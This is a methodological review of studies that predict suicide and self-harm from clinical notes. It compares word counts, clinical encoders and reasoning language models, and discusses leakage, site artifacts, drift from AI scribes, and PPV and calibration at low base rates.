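The team used three clinical language models called BioClinicalBERT, Clinical Longformer and Clinical BigBird. All three are encoders, which turn text into numbers and do not write replies. They had already been trained on other medical text, including intensive care notes from a Boston hospital, and the team did not train them further on VA notes. BioClinicalBERT can take in 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the team split longer notes into overlapping chunks. The other two can take in 4,096. Each note became an embedding of 768 numbers, and XGBoost learned which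 patterns in those numbers were more common among people who died by suicide.

For each risk group, the team used notes from up to 30, 90 or 270 days before death, leaving out the last few days. They also repeated every test with 61 structured variables added, including age, diagnoses, prescriptions and visits. The embedding columns below give the highest AUC among the three language models.

| Risk group and period | Word counts | Best embedding | Word counts plus structured data | Best embedding plus structured data |
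|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 30 days | 0.629 | 0.644 | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Low, 90 days | 0.611 | 0.641 | 0.687 | 0.690 |
| Low, 270 days | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.710 | 0.714 |
| Moderate, 30 days | 0.546 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.698 |
| Moderate, 90 days | 0.616 | 0.621 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| Moderate, 270 days | 0.596 | 0.624 | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| High, 30 days | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.751 | 0.748 |
| High, 90 days | 0.561 | 0.548 | 0.651 | 0.691 |
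| High, 270 days | 0.519 | 0.523 | 0.650 | 0.678 |

The article reports that language models did better than word counts in seven of nine text-only comparisons, but each comparison used the best of three language models against a single word-count model. If all four methods were equally good and their errors were independent, a language model would come first three quarters of the time by chance, or in about 6.75 of nine comparisons. The errors are probably related, which would lower that number somewhat. Any one language model chosen in advance would have shown much less of an advantage. BigBird beat word counts five times and tied once, BioClinicalBERT won five times, and Longformer won four.

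The standard errors lead to the same conclusion. They are about 0.02 in the low- and moderate-risk groups and a little over 0.03 in the high-risk group, and most differences between methods are smaller than these errors. The clearest exception is the moderate-risk group at 30 days, where all three language models did better than word counts. That word-count result is puzzling, as we will see.

The embeddings may have underperformed because the team averaged the numbers for all the words in a note, then averaged the predictions for all of a patient's notes. In a 600-word note, a 12-word sentence about feeling like a burden supplies 2% of the words in the average. The models also had no information about the order of the notes, so "hopeless in May, better in June" and the reverse would look the same.

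Preparing the text may also have removed too much information. The researchers deleted punctuation and common words such as "the" and "was". If the language models received this stripped text, as the description suggests, their input was quite unlike the text they were trained on. Standard lists of common words often include "no" and "not", so some denials might have been lost too.

### How much of the gain came from structured data?

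Adding structured data helped far more than changing how the program represented the text. In the high-risk group at 30 days, adding structured data to word counts raised the AUC from 0.604 to 0.751. This gain is surprising because the patients were already matched on a score built from structured data.

This is because matching on the percentile balances only the total risk score. Two patients can reach the same percentile for different reasons, and those reasons may still help predict suicide. In the full sample, 38.8% of the patients who died by suicide had a substance use diagnosis, compared with 32.5% of controls, and 3.6% were women, compared with 6.9% of controls. A model that has those details can correct REACH VET where its weights don't suit these patients.

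The team did not test the structured variables without text, so we don't know how much the notes contributed to the AUC of 0.751. The bell-curve formula gives a rough estimate. If the text score and the structured variables were independent, the structured variables alone would have had an AUC of about 0.73, and the notes would have added about 0.02. If the two overlap, the notes could have added less.

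Any matched AUC above 0.5 shows that notes contain information REACH VET did not use, but a better model of the structured data might have found some of the same information in the codes. The matching used scores from 2017 and 2018, long before REACH VET 2.0 and its 650 predictors, so notes may add less to the new version than to the old one.

The percentile is also coarse at the top. Everyone in the top 1% has the same value, though their risk varies a great deal and REACH VET contacts only a tenth of them. A patient in the top 0.1% could therefore be matched with controls who barely reached the top 1%, and the notes could help tell them apart by repeating facts that REACH VET already uses. Dimambro and colleagues checked that REACH VET's AUC was 0.50 in their sample, but if they calculated it from the percentile, that result was almost guaranteed.

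### Two results for the same patients

For moderate-risk veterans with up to 30 days of notes, Dimambro and colleagues report an AUC of 0.65 using word counts, while the embedding study reports 0.546. Both teams used XGBoost on patients from the same sample. Each result has a standard error of about 0.018, so the gap is about four times the typical chance difference between two test sets.

The two studies used notes from almost the same period. Dimambro's team kept notes from 5 to 30 days before death, and the embedding study removed all notes written within six days of death. A note from the extra day could be important for some patients, but one day in 25 seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

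The embedding study excluded patients who had more than six times the average number of notes, while Dimambro's team reports no such rule. Excluding them might matter because patients with many notes supply a large share of the training data. But Levis and colleagues also excluded these patients and still reached 0.67 across all risk groups with XGBoost.

The filters for rare words differed more. Dimambro's team kept any word or pair that occurred in at least 100 notes, while the embedding study required it to occur in at least 1% of them. Dimambro's moderate-risk group had 107,532 notes, so a 1% rule would have removed everything that occurred in fewer than about 1,075. A phrase such as "gave notice at work" might occur in 400 notes, and only Dimambro's model could have learned from it. A phrase that common has a reasonable chance of being a useful sign, unlike the rare words in the Durkheim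 Project, which often came from one or two patients.

My best guess is that the word filter is the main cause, but it doesn't fit the results in the high-risk group. A 1% rule would have been nearly as strict there, at about 920 notes, yet the two word-count results were close (0.62 and 0.604). That group had fewer than 90 deaths in Dimambro's test set, so the results could be close by chance.

The embedding study also differed in first removing identifying details from the notes, which might have removed names that a model could use to recognize a particular clinic or clinician. It divided notes into training and test sets without reporting that each patient's notes stayed together. If some patients had notes in both sets, that would normally raise the AUC, so it can't explain why the embedding study's result was lower.

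The research groups overlap and have the same data, so they could settle this by rerunning one model with the other's filters. Until someone does, the gap of 0.02 between word counts and embeddings is weak evidence that either method is better, because two versions of word counting differ by 0.10.

### Asking a reasoning model for a risk score

Encoders need a second program to learn which embeddings are associated with suicide. A newer approach is to ask a general language model to estimate risk directly from a note. McCoy and Perlis (2025) did this in *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk*, using discharge notes from two academic hospitals in Massachusetts.

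The researchers started with 458,053 adults hospitalized for medical or surgical care between 2005 and 2014. Of these, 1,995 later died by suicide or accident. The researchers matched each of them with five other patients on age, sex, race, insurance, hospital, year and burden of illness. The main model was a small version of Meta's Llama, further trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and it ran on an ordinary Apple computer. In the prompt, the researchers listed risk and protective factors and asked for the risk of suicide in the next 12 months as a number between 0 and 1. The model generated several paragraphs of reasoning and then the number.

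The researchers report a c-statistic, which is a version of the AUC that takes account of when people died:

| Model | c-statistic |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.64 |
| The same Llama 3.1 trained to reason | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 |

None of these models had trained on the patients in the study, so overfitting to them is not a concern. The scores also contained information that some of the structured data lacked. A score of 1 on the reasoning model's scale corresponded to 4.65 times the rate of death by suicide or accident at a score of 0, and still 3.61 times after adjustment for factors such as age, psychiatric codes and earlier visits. But McCoy and Perlis say that neither their model nor GPT-4o separates patients well enough for clinical use.

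These results are hard to apply to suicide because the outcome also included accidental deaths. The researchers had a fair reason for including them, since coroners sometimes record a suicide as an accident. But genuine accidents probably outnumber suicides in the group by a wide margin, so the c-statistics mostly measure how well a model that was asked about suicide predicts accidental death. When the researchers looked only at certified suicides, the result was similar (a ratio of 4.47), but the 95% interval widened to between 2.19 and 9.12, which suggests there were only a few hundred suicides. The model was also asked about the next 12 months, while the study followed patients for about five years on average.

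### Can a clinician trust the stated reasons?

Reasoning models are attractive mainly because a clinician can read how they apparently reached a score. McCoy and Perlis sorted the generated reasoning into 25 topics by which words tended to occur together, then checked which topics were associated with death. Reasoning about substance abuse was more common for patients who died by suicide or accident. Among the patients with the lowest scores, those for whom the model's reasoning discussed falls were more likely to die than the rest. This suggests that the model identified the fall in the note but gave it little weight, which would be correct when predicting suicide but not accidental death.

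The language model's reasoning included access to lethal means more often for patients who survived. The researchers suggest that these passages may have been stating that a patient had no such access. Their topic method, like a bag of words, ignores negation, so it can't distinguish "has access" from "has no access".

This analysis shows which subjects come up when the scores are right or wrong, but not whether the reasoning determined the score. A model could generate a sensible paragraph about alcohol and isolation, then a number that depended mostly on the patient's age or the length of the note. Researchers could test for this by deleting the sentence about alcohol from the note and checking whether the score falls, or by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the score moves while the stated reasons stay the same. The study included neither test. McCoy and Perlis acknowledge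 that when an ordinary language model explains an answer afterwards, nobody knows how far the explanation reflects the actual process. Reasoning that comes before the answer is more promising, but it needs the same kind of test.

Learning to reason also didn't make the small Llama model more accurate, so it is only worthwhile if the reasons the model gives are useful. For now, a clinician could reasonably use them to find relevant passages in the note. If the model lists "recent relapse", the clinician can find the relapse in the text and judge its importance, without assuming that the relapse explains the score.

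### What more recent models might change

The encoders tested on veterans' notes are much older than today's models. BERT, the design behind BioClinicalBERT, dates from 2018, and the original Longformer and BigBird came out in 2020. The clinical versions each have fewer than 200 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the Llama model that ran on a desktop computer. The researchers chose these encoders because they could run inside the VA's protected systems, and describe the results as a baseline. The encoders' AUC of 0.644 is therefore weak evidence about what a current model could do with the same notes.

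On the same Massachusetts discharge notes, the c-statistic rose from 0.62 to 0.64 to 0.67 as the models became larger and more capable. Those models are all from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones might do better still, but three results are only weak evidence of a trend.

A current model could also avoid some of the crude steps in the veterans' studies. It could process a year of notes in order, identify when a patient has stopped mentioning his daughter, and recognise a pasted questionnaire. Better reading has already helped with detection, where the answer is in the notes. In prediction, the outcome depends partly on events after the last note, such as an argument or a job loss, which a model cannot recover from the notes however well it reads them.

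To find out how much the forecast could still improve, researchers could run a current model on the matched veterans, with the prompt fixed in advance. They would need to compare it with the best structured model, tested with and without the notes. They would also need to count the people with no recent notes, because they would receive no score from the text.

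## Does a model learn about the patient or the record-keeping, and does it work elsewhere?

A clinical note reflects the clinic as well as the patient. Suppose two men are equally depressed, but one attends a clinic where staff complete a suicide screening form at every visit and the other sees a doctor who writes two lines. The word "suicide" will occur far more often in the first man's notes, so a model that counts words may rate his risk higher for that reason alone. If people who later attempt suicide are more likely to go to clinics that use the form, the model's AUC will look good even though the model has mostly learned which clinics use the form.

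Some of these signals are useless because they won't exist when a clinic uses the model. Others do indicate risk, but clinicians already know about them.

### Notes from after the event

The most misleading notes are those written after a death that appear to predate it. Suppose a man dies on the 3rd, his family phones the clinic on the 4th, and the official date of death is the 6th. The nurse's note about the call would then be dated two days before his recorded death. A model could learn that the word "condolences" predicts suicide, which would raise its test score without helping it identify living patients at risk.

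This is one reason the later studies of veterans left out the last five or six days of notes. Dimambro and colleagues did so in case the recorded date of death was wrong, and *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* did so both for that reason and to exclude notes written in an acute crisis. Poulin and colleagues left no gap, so a two-day error in the recorded date could have let in a note about the death itself.

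A gap of five or six days before the death protects against small dating errors. It doesn't help if the date is wrong by two weeks, or if a clinician hears of the death and only then finishes an overdue note for an earlier visit. It also doesn't guarantee that the model found something new, because a crisis that staff recorded ten days before the death is still in the data.

*From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on intensive care, describes such a gap as a blunt instrument, since the final day or two may also contain the most useful signs. It recommends checking that every note was written before the moment of prediction, and reporting results with and without the last 24 and 48 hours. Suicide researchers could similarly compare gaps of zero, two, five and ten days. A sharp fall in AUC between zero and two days would be suspicious, but real warning signs also cluster near a death. Someone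 would have to read the notes that made the difference to tell which explanation fits.

Studies of suicide attempts have a more common version of this problem. A woman who attempts suicide on 1 March may get a diagnosis code in the emergency department that day, another on the ward on 2 March, and a third at a follow-up visit on 20 March. If researchers treat the third code as a new attempt, the model can "predict" it from notes that describe the 1 March attempt.

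In *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes*, Bentley, Madsen and colleagues (2024) checked 1,015 pairs of consecutive suicide attempt codes against the records of 300 patients. In 82% of pairs, both codes referred to the same attempt. They had chosen patients with codes close together, but the figure was still 71% in a smaller sample without that restriction.

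A gap of a few days between two codes doesn't show that they refer to different attempts. Even when the codes were 8 to 14 days apart, 60% of pairs referred to the same attempt. The setting in which a code was recorded helps more. Bentley and colleagues suggest counting a code as a new attempt only if it comes from an emergency department at least five days after the previous code, a rule that was right about 90% of the time.

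### The number of notes

People in crisis see more clinicians, so they have more notes. The number of notes can influence a model's prediction even if the model isn't given a count, because a longer text is more likely to contain an alarming phrase.

Cases and controls can differ greatly in how many notes they have. In the Florida study by Bunnell and colleagues, patients with a self-harm code had an average of 11.6 notes from around the time of the event, while controls had about two from around their latest visit. In the data for predicting later self-harm, controls had more notes, with 164 per control and 36 per case. The researchers had matched the groups on number of notes, so it is unclear why such large differences remained. Because the direction of the difference reversed between two data sets from the same hospital, it probably depends more on how the researchers chose the patients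 than on the patients themselves.

Among the veterans, the difference in the number of notes was small. Low-risk patients who died by suicide had 9.1 notes on average and their controls had 7.0, while in the high-risk group the controls had slightly more. Dimambro's team also averaged the scores of each patient's notes, so having more notes didn't automatically raise the patient's overall score.

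To test whether a model relies on the amount of documentation, researchers can train another model on only the number and length of each patient's notes. If its AUC is close to that of the full model, the words add little to the prediction. Researchers can also sample the same number of notes from every patient to remove differences in count. A high count can be a useful signal, since frequent visits can indicate risk, but a health service can count visits from structured data without analyzing the notes.

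### Templates, forms and local abbreviations

Templates add the same words to thousands of notes. Dimambro's team kept the template text because it might help prediction, and it may have done so. Their model for moderate-risk patients relied on words such as "objective", "management" and "health". "Objective" is a standard heading for examination findings, so it may show only which kind of note a clinician wrote, not what the examination found. In one model from Florida, the most important term was "mdm" (medical decision making), another common heading.

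A form's presence in a patient's notes can be informative if staff use the form only when they are worried. The model then learns that someone was worried enough to open it, which is real information but not new to the staff. If staff must complete the form for everyone, only the answers are useful.

Researchers could delete sentences that recur word for word across many notes and retrain the model. They could also train a second model on the headings alone. If it predicts suicide nearly as well as the model trained on full notes, the full-note model has mostly learned where and why the patient was seen.

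Local abbreviations work in a similar way. At the Medical University of South Carolina, "iop" was one of the words that most distinguished notes about self-harm, because it stood for the hospital's Institute of Psychiatry. In an eye clinic, it means intraocular pressure. The Florida model's top words for detection included "baker", "act" and "ba", which refer to the Baker Act, a state law that allows emergency detention for up to 72 hours for a mental health examination. In Florida these words are good evidence of a psychiatric emergency, but one that staff already know about, and the words would mean little in Ohio.

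### A worry that is already in the notes

A model may also give a patient a high score because a clinician has already written that the patient might be suicidal. In the South Carolina notes from one to six months before self-harm, the terms that most distinguished cases from controls included "si" (suicidal ideation), "suicidal" and "safety". These are reasonable predictors, but if the model flags a patient because a psychiatrist wrote "high risk, SI with plan", the psychiatrist learns nothing new from the flag.

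A risk score may still help a colleague. An emergency doctor may have time to read only three of a patient's 160 notes, and the psychiatrist's warning may be in the fortieth. Bunnell and colleagues make this argument for patients whose risk appears in old notes but not in the list of current problems at the front of the record. For this purpose, though, a detection program that displays the psychiatrist's sentence would probably be better than a risk score, because the doctor can judge the sentence directly.

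*Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, a 2025 Swedish review, examined the hospital records of people who had received care for physical illness before they died by suicide. Only about a quarter of the records mentioned suicidality in the last two years of life, and 6% noted a raised risk. Staff were more likely to mention suicidality if the patient also had psychiatric care. For most of these patients, a model limited to the physical-care notes would have had to detect a risk that staff had not recorded.

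Researchers should therefore report separately how well a model performs for patients whose notes had never mentioned suicidal thoughts or acts. If the AUC in that group is near 0.5, the model is passing on concerns clinicians have already recorded. That can be useful, but it doesn't support a claim that the model finds people clinicians have missed.

### Do skin and bowel complaints mean anything?

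The team that compared language models on veterans' notes found that physical terms such as "skin" and "bowel" were prominent in some of the groups of notes their models formed. They argue that these words may reflect real vulnerability. Cancer and inflammatory bowel disease are associated with suicide, drug withdrawal can cause physical symptoms, and an earlier attempt can leave injuries that need care.

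All of this is plausible, but nurses on many wards check every patient's skin for pressure sores and record bowel movements each shift. Even a healthy finding such as "skin intact, bowels open" therefore shows that the patient was in hospital. The same study lists "shift", "hygiene", "assist", "bed" and "fall" among its models' important words, which suggests that at least some of the signal came from routine inpatient nursing.

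A hospital stay is also associated with suicide risk, so the skin-related words could be useful whether they reflect an illness or routine nursing checks during a stay. They add new information only if they reveal an illness that the codes miss. Researchers could check this by comparing inpatients on similar wards, whose notes all contain the nursing checks, and by reading the sentences to see whether they report a problem or a normal result. A word can also be prominent in a group of notes without raising anyone's score, so the list alone doesn't show that skin complaints predicted suicide.

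### The same method in South Carolina and Florida

If a model has learned one hospital's record-keeping habits, it should do worse at another hospital. The best-known attempt to repeat a note-based result began with *Identifying and Predicting Intentional Self-Harm in Electronic Health Record Clinical Notes*, in which Jihad Obeid and colleagues used a convolutional neural network on notes from the South Carolina hospital.

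The network turns each word into 200 numbers, then passes filters over the text, each covering three, four or five words at a time. Each filter learns to respond to certain kinds of phrase, and the network keeps only that filter's strongest response anywhere in the patient's notes. It then combines these responses into a probability. Because the filters cover several words, the network can in principle recognise a negation such as "not suicidal".

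Obeid and colleagues matched 835 patients who had a self-harm code with 1,670 controls by demographics and by the types and length of their notes. They gave the network notes from within 24 hours of the coded event for detection, and notes from 180 to 30 days before the first coded event for prediction. They trained it on patients from 2012 to 2017 and tested it on patients from 2018 and 2019.

Bunnell's team, which included Obeid, repeated the method at the University of South Florida and Tampa General Hospital. They trained on 2015 to 2019 and tested on 2020 and 2021. These are the results for the version of the network that performed best at prediction in both places:

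| | South Carolina | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: AUC against diagnosis codes | 0.999 | 0.986 |
| Detection: AUC against human reviewers | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| Prediction: AUC | 0.882 | 0.817 |
| Prediction: sensitivity | 69% | 56% |
| Prediction: PPV | 86% | 76% |
| Prediction: share of test patients who were cases | 50% | 33% |

Detection worked very well at both hospitals. It may have been easier in Florida, where most of the cases' notes came from the emergency department and controls more often had routine progress notes. "Ed", for emergency department, was the most important word in one of the Florida models. But the South Carolina team matched cases and controls on note type and length and still reached 0.999, so those differences can't be the main reason detection works.

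Prediction was clearly harder in Florida, where the AUC was 0.065 lower. Each test had only 106 patients with later self-harm, so this is about the largest gap that chance would usually produce. The South Carolina article's interval is much narrower (0.871 to 0.891) because it covers only variation between training runs. Florida's lower PPV comes entirely from its larger share of controls. With equal numbers of cases and controls, its PPV would also have been 86%, so the real difference at the chosen cut-offs is in sensitivity.

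The network's advantage over simpler methods was also small. In Florida, a random forest that used word counts had an AUC of 0.790 for prediction, not significantly lower than the network's 0.817.

Some of the "predicted" events may have already happened. Reviewers in South Carolina read the notes of 100 patients with a self-harm code and found no current self-harm in 16 of them, but 14 of those 16 had notes that mentioned past self-harm. In Florida, 39 of 200 coded patients had no current event in their notes. If the prediction data contain similar errors, some "first" events could be old attempts that were coded late, and a 30-day gap wouldn't prevent that.

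Bunnell's team trained a new network on Florida notes, which showed that the method can work at a second hospital, but not that the South Carolina model does. They say that moving the trained model was not feasible because of funding and regulatory restrictions. A 2020 study of structured data, *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, likewise trained a separate model in each of five American health systems, even though diagnosis codes are far more standardized than notes. A retrained model can rely on "baker" where the original relied on "iop", so both models can do well at their own sites even if neither would work at the other.

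### A finished model at a second hospital

*Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a finished model at a second hospital, though only for detecting self-harm. The model uses the short notes that nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. The team built it with notes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital from 2012 to 2017. Then, without changing the model or its cut-off, they tested it on 329,655 later notes from the same hospital and 316,877 from a regional hospital about 150 km away.

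| | Melbourne, 2012–2017 test notes | Melbourne, 2018–2021 | Regional hospital, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Precision-recall AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| PPV | 79% | 77% | 71% |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 76% | 73% |

The ordinary AUC does not change, because fewer than 2% of the notes described self-harm and nearly all the rest were easy to rank below them. The precision-recall AUC summarises PPV and sensitivity across all cut-offs, so false alarms affect it more. Random guessing would give a precision-recall AUC of about 0.02 here.

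The decline had several possible causes. The regional notes were about twice as long, and self-harm there more often involved medicines, so drug names and units had a different significance. Spelling correction limited the effect of misspellings. It used a dictionary built in Melbourne but worked about as well at the regional hospital. Without this correction, the best precision-recall AUC in development was 0.81 instead of 0.85.

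Errors were also larger in some periods than the ten-year averages suggest. At the regional hospital, PPV fell from early 2017 to early 2019 and then recovered, while sensitivity was low before mid-2015 and fell again from late 2020. Rozova and colleagues think the system is good enough to track population trends in self-harm, where false alarms and missed cases can roughly cancel out, but not to make decisions about individual patients.

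Retraining on local notes fixed the problem but took a lot of work. A model trained only on the region's notes needed all six years of them, from 2012 to 2017, to match the original model's accuracy. The team estimates that labelling those notes takes 6,320 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person.

A forecasting model would probably lose more accuracy than this, because it relies on weaker signs than an explicit description of self-harm. A general language model, such as the one McCoy and Perlis used, might work better at other hospitals because it wasn't trained on one hospital's abbreviations. It could still misread abbreviations, and each new site would need to check its cut-off.

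### When note-writing changes

A model can also fail at the hospital where it was developed if the data there gradually or suddenly stop resembling the data it was trained on. Researchers call this drift. The veterans' notes date from 2017 and 2018, and the team that compared language models says any such model would need recalibrating on recent notes before use.

Recalibration adjusts the scores to match how often the outcome now occurs. That is enough if a new screening form raises everyone's score by a similar amount. If only half the clinics adopt the form, their patients will rank above equally ill patients at other clinics, and the model needs retraining to correct the ranking.

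The Australian records show several such changes. Notes at both hospitals became less detailed during the pandemic, and in Melbourne sensitivity dipped in early 2020 and then stabilised. When the regional hospital introduced a new record system around April 2019, the language of its notes suddenly became more like Melbourne's. PPV recovered at about the same time, though the study doesn't establish that the new system caused this. Rozova's team found these shifts because they checked accuracy every three months, which requires a steady supply of notes labelled by people.

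Patients' access to their notes may be another cause of drift. Since 2021, federal rules have required American health services to let patients read most of their notes online without delay. A clinician who expects the patient to read a note might leave out a suspicion or phrase it more gently, and a model would then miss a sign it used to rely on. The veterans' notes, the South Carolina notes and nearly all of the Florida notes predate the rules, so these studies can't show whether this has happened.

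### Notes drafted by AI

The evidence is better for AI scribes, programs that record a conversation between clinician and patient and draft the note. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. A quarter came from visits with an AI scribe, a quarter from visits with a human scribe, and the rest from visits with no scribe, either before or after AI scribes came into use. The groups had almost identical average scores on a standard depression questionnaire.

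GPT-4o then rated the symptoms in each note from 0 to 10. For negative emotions such as fear and sadness, the average rating was 2.05 with an AI scribe, 1.79 with a human scribe and 1.57 in recent notes with no scribe. Ratings for the other five kinds of symptom were also highest with an AI scribe. Note length doesn't fully explain the higher ratings, because the human scribes' notes were the longest.

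Doctors with an AI scribe entered a depression code at 9% of visits, compared with 12% of recent visits without one. When a clinic starts using a scribe, a text-based model might therefore raise a patient's score, while a code-based model might lower it. The scribe may not have caused the whole difference, because the study was not randomised and fewer patients in the AI group already had a recent depression code. But Castro and colleagues show that notes can change considerably while patients' own answers stay the same.

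The effect of AI scribes on notes also varies. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, from 2026, found that AI notes were longer but recorded fewer symptoms. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study in which emergency notes became shorter. A hospital therefore can't apply one standard correction for AI scribes. It would have to run its suicide model on AI-drafted and clinician-written notes of the same visits and compare the scores.

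Errors in software-drafted notes matter as well as their style. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites one study in which 70% of drafts contained an error, and another in which 26.3% of key clinical details were missing or wrong. Clinicians are supposed to correct the drafts, so finished notes should be better. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that any errors clinicians miss can carry through to models that predict risk. It also describes cases in which the software left out symptoms relevant to safety.

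Scribes also omit what nobody says aloud. In the general-practice study, doctors often had to add examination findings by hand because they had not said them aloud. A psychiatrist is even less likely to tell a patient that he seems to be hiding something or that she is uneasy about letting him go home. Unless she types these impressions in afterwards, the note will not contain them.

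## What does a warning mean when suicide is rare?

Suppose a health service runs a prediction model on 100,000 patients, 30 of whom will die by suicide within a year. The model performs as the Durkheim model did in testing, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 61%. It flags about 20 of the 30 people who will die. It also flags 39% of everyone else, or about 39,000 people. Roughly one in 1,900 flagged patients dies by suicide that year.

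This example illustrates the arithmetic and isn't a forecast. The Durkheim patients were not a general population, so sensitivity and specificity would probably differ among ordinary patients.

### Calculating PPV from the base rate

The same calculation as a formula, with $\pi$ for the base rate, is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

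The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of all patients whom the model flags correctly, divided by the share it flags in total. Here the PPV is 0.05%.

When an outcome is this rare, almost all flagged patients are false alarms, so the share of flagged patients who would die depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the model found all 30 people with its specificity unchanged, about one flagged patient in 1,300 would die. If it still found only 20 but had a specificity of 99%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and one flagged patient in 50 would die.

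The Durkheim model couldn't reach 99% specificity without losing sensitivity, because a higher cut-off also excludes some people who will die. If its scores followed bell curves, sensitivity would fall to about 6%, and the model would flag about two of the 30 people who will die.

PPV also rises if the health service scores patients from a higher-risk group. A meta-analysis of 100 studies, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, found 484 suicides per 100,000 person-years after discharge from psychiatric hospitals. The table treats this rate as 484 deaths among 100,000 patients followed for a year.

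| Sensitivity and specificity | Flagged patients per death, general patients | Flagged patients per death, discharged inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| 68% and 61% | 1,900 | 117 |
| 68% and 99% | 50 | 4 |
| 6% and 99% | 570 | 36 |

The length of the forecast also affects PPV. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*, a 2026 Swedish study, cites a pooled rate of 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first week after discharge. The risk is highest in that week, but because a week is short, only about 57 of every 100,000 patients die by suicide during it. A warning about the coming week therefore has a lower PPV than an equally accurate warning about the coming year.

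### Why balanced samples look so good

In the Durkheim test, 47 of the 74 patients the model flagged had died by suicide, a PPV of 64%. The same sensitivity and specificity gave a PPV of 0.05% in the example above. The PPV was higher in the test only because half of the patients had died by suicide, a far larger share than in the example.

The South Carolina network that predicted self-harm had a PPV of 86%, also in a test where half the patients were cases. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, use 1.5% as the yearly rate of self-harm in the general population. At that rate, the network's PPV would be between 8% and 9%.

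This conversion works less well for the samples matched on REACH VET scores, because it corrects for the number of controls but not for their unusual risk.

Accuracy is also misleading when cases are few, as with the veterans' models that flagged almost nobody. A program that never flagged anyone would correctly classify 99.97% of the 100,000 patients, while the Durkheim model would correctly classify 61%. Accuracy also gives a missed death the same weight as an unnecessary phone call.

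### What calibration adds

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among patients it gives a 2% risk, about 2 in 100 should die by suicide. A model trained on a balanced sample will be badly calibrated in a clinic, because half the patients in its training data died by suicide.

If the training sample differs from the clinic only in its share of cases, $s$, a simple correction is possible:

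$$\text{true odds} = \text{model's odds}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{s/(1-s)}$$

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of cases and controls gives a patient an 80% probability of suicide, or odds of 4. If 30 in every 100,000 patients die by suicide, the corrected odds are 0.0012, a risk of about 0.12%. A clinician who took the 80% literally might have the patient admitted.

Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, made this kind of correction. They made five copies of each hospital stay followed by a suicide, drew an equal number of other stays, and trained their models on the balanced set. They then reweighted the records to recover the true rates.

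Training on balanced data can make a model rank patients less accurately, and correcting its probabilities afterward doesn't fix this because it leaves the patients in the same order. In *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026) trained models on Maryland records with different ratios of controls to suicides, and always tested them at the sample's natural ratio. In the hospital data, training on all the controls instead of one per suicide barely changed the ordinary AUC, but raised the precision-recall AUC from 0.045 to 0.246. The balanced model's training data probably included too few controls for it to rank the highest-scoring patients well.

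Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that suicide researchers have almost entirely overlooked calibration. They want models to report each patient's probability instead of a label of high or low risk, which treats two people just either side of a cut-off as very different. Their example is OxSATS, an 11-item calculator that estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm. It had an AUC of 0.77 and reasonably good calibration on new patients. (Fazel helped to build it.)

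A well-calibrated model can still be useless for deciding whom to call. A model that gave all 100,000 patients the same risk of 0.03% would be perfectly calibrated on average, but it would not identify which patients were at higher risk.

### What reviews of PPV have found

The recent dispute over PPV began with *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review by Belsher and colleagues. Most of the models they reviewed had a PPV below 1% for death by suicide.

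Kitchen and colleagues cite results from an earlier review, apparently the same one. Across 11 studies, PPV correlated almost perfectly with the suicide rate (r = 0.971), while sensitivity was not significantly correlated with it (r = 0.262). Most of the PPV correlation follows from the formula for PPV. If each study flags roughly the top 5% of patients, PPV has to rise with the base rate. The sensitivity result is much less certain, because with only 11 studies the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.7.

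One worked example in the same paragraph must contain a mistake. For a model with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it correctly gives a PPV of 0.02 at 20 suicides per 100,000, but it gives 0.33 at 50 per 100,000, where the formula gives 0.05. A PPV of 0.33 requires 500 suicides per 100,000, so the 50 is probably a typo for 500.

The Maryland data show the opposite pattern: across eight groups of patients, such as those with a psychiatric diagnosis, sensitivity rose with the suicide rate and PPV did not. This is because Kitchen's team used the same cut-off for every group, flagging only patients with a predicted probability above 50%. If a model is calibrated, more than half of the people above that cut-off will die by suicide, however rare suicide is in their group. Fewer people reach the cut-off when suicide is rarer, so sensitivity falls. Whether PPV or sensitivity changes with the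 suicide rate therefore depends on how researchers set the cut-off.

I would not rely on the Maryland PPVs themselves, which reached 0.93 for psychiatric patients in the insurance data. The ratios in the article imply that the team compared all 1,944 people who died by suicide, from the hospital and insurance records combined, with living patients from only one source at a time. The model may therefore have partly learned to tell the two sources apart.

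Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies. In cohort studies, the pooled sensitivity for suicide was 45% and the specificity was 95%. The reviewers summarise models by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 - specificity). A flag multiplies a patient's odds of the outcome by this ratio. The Durkheim model's ratio was about 1.8, and the pooled ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9.

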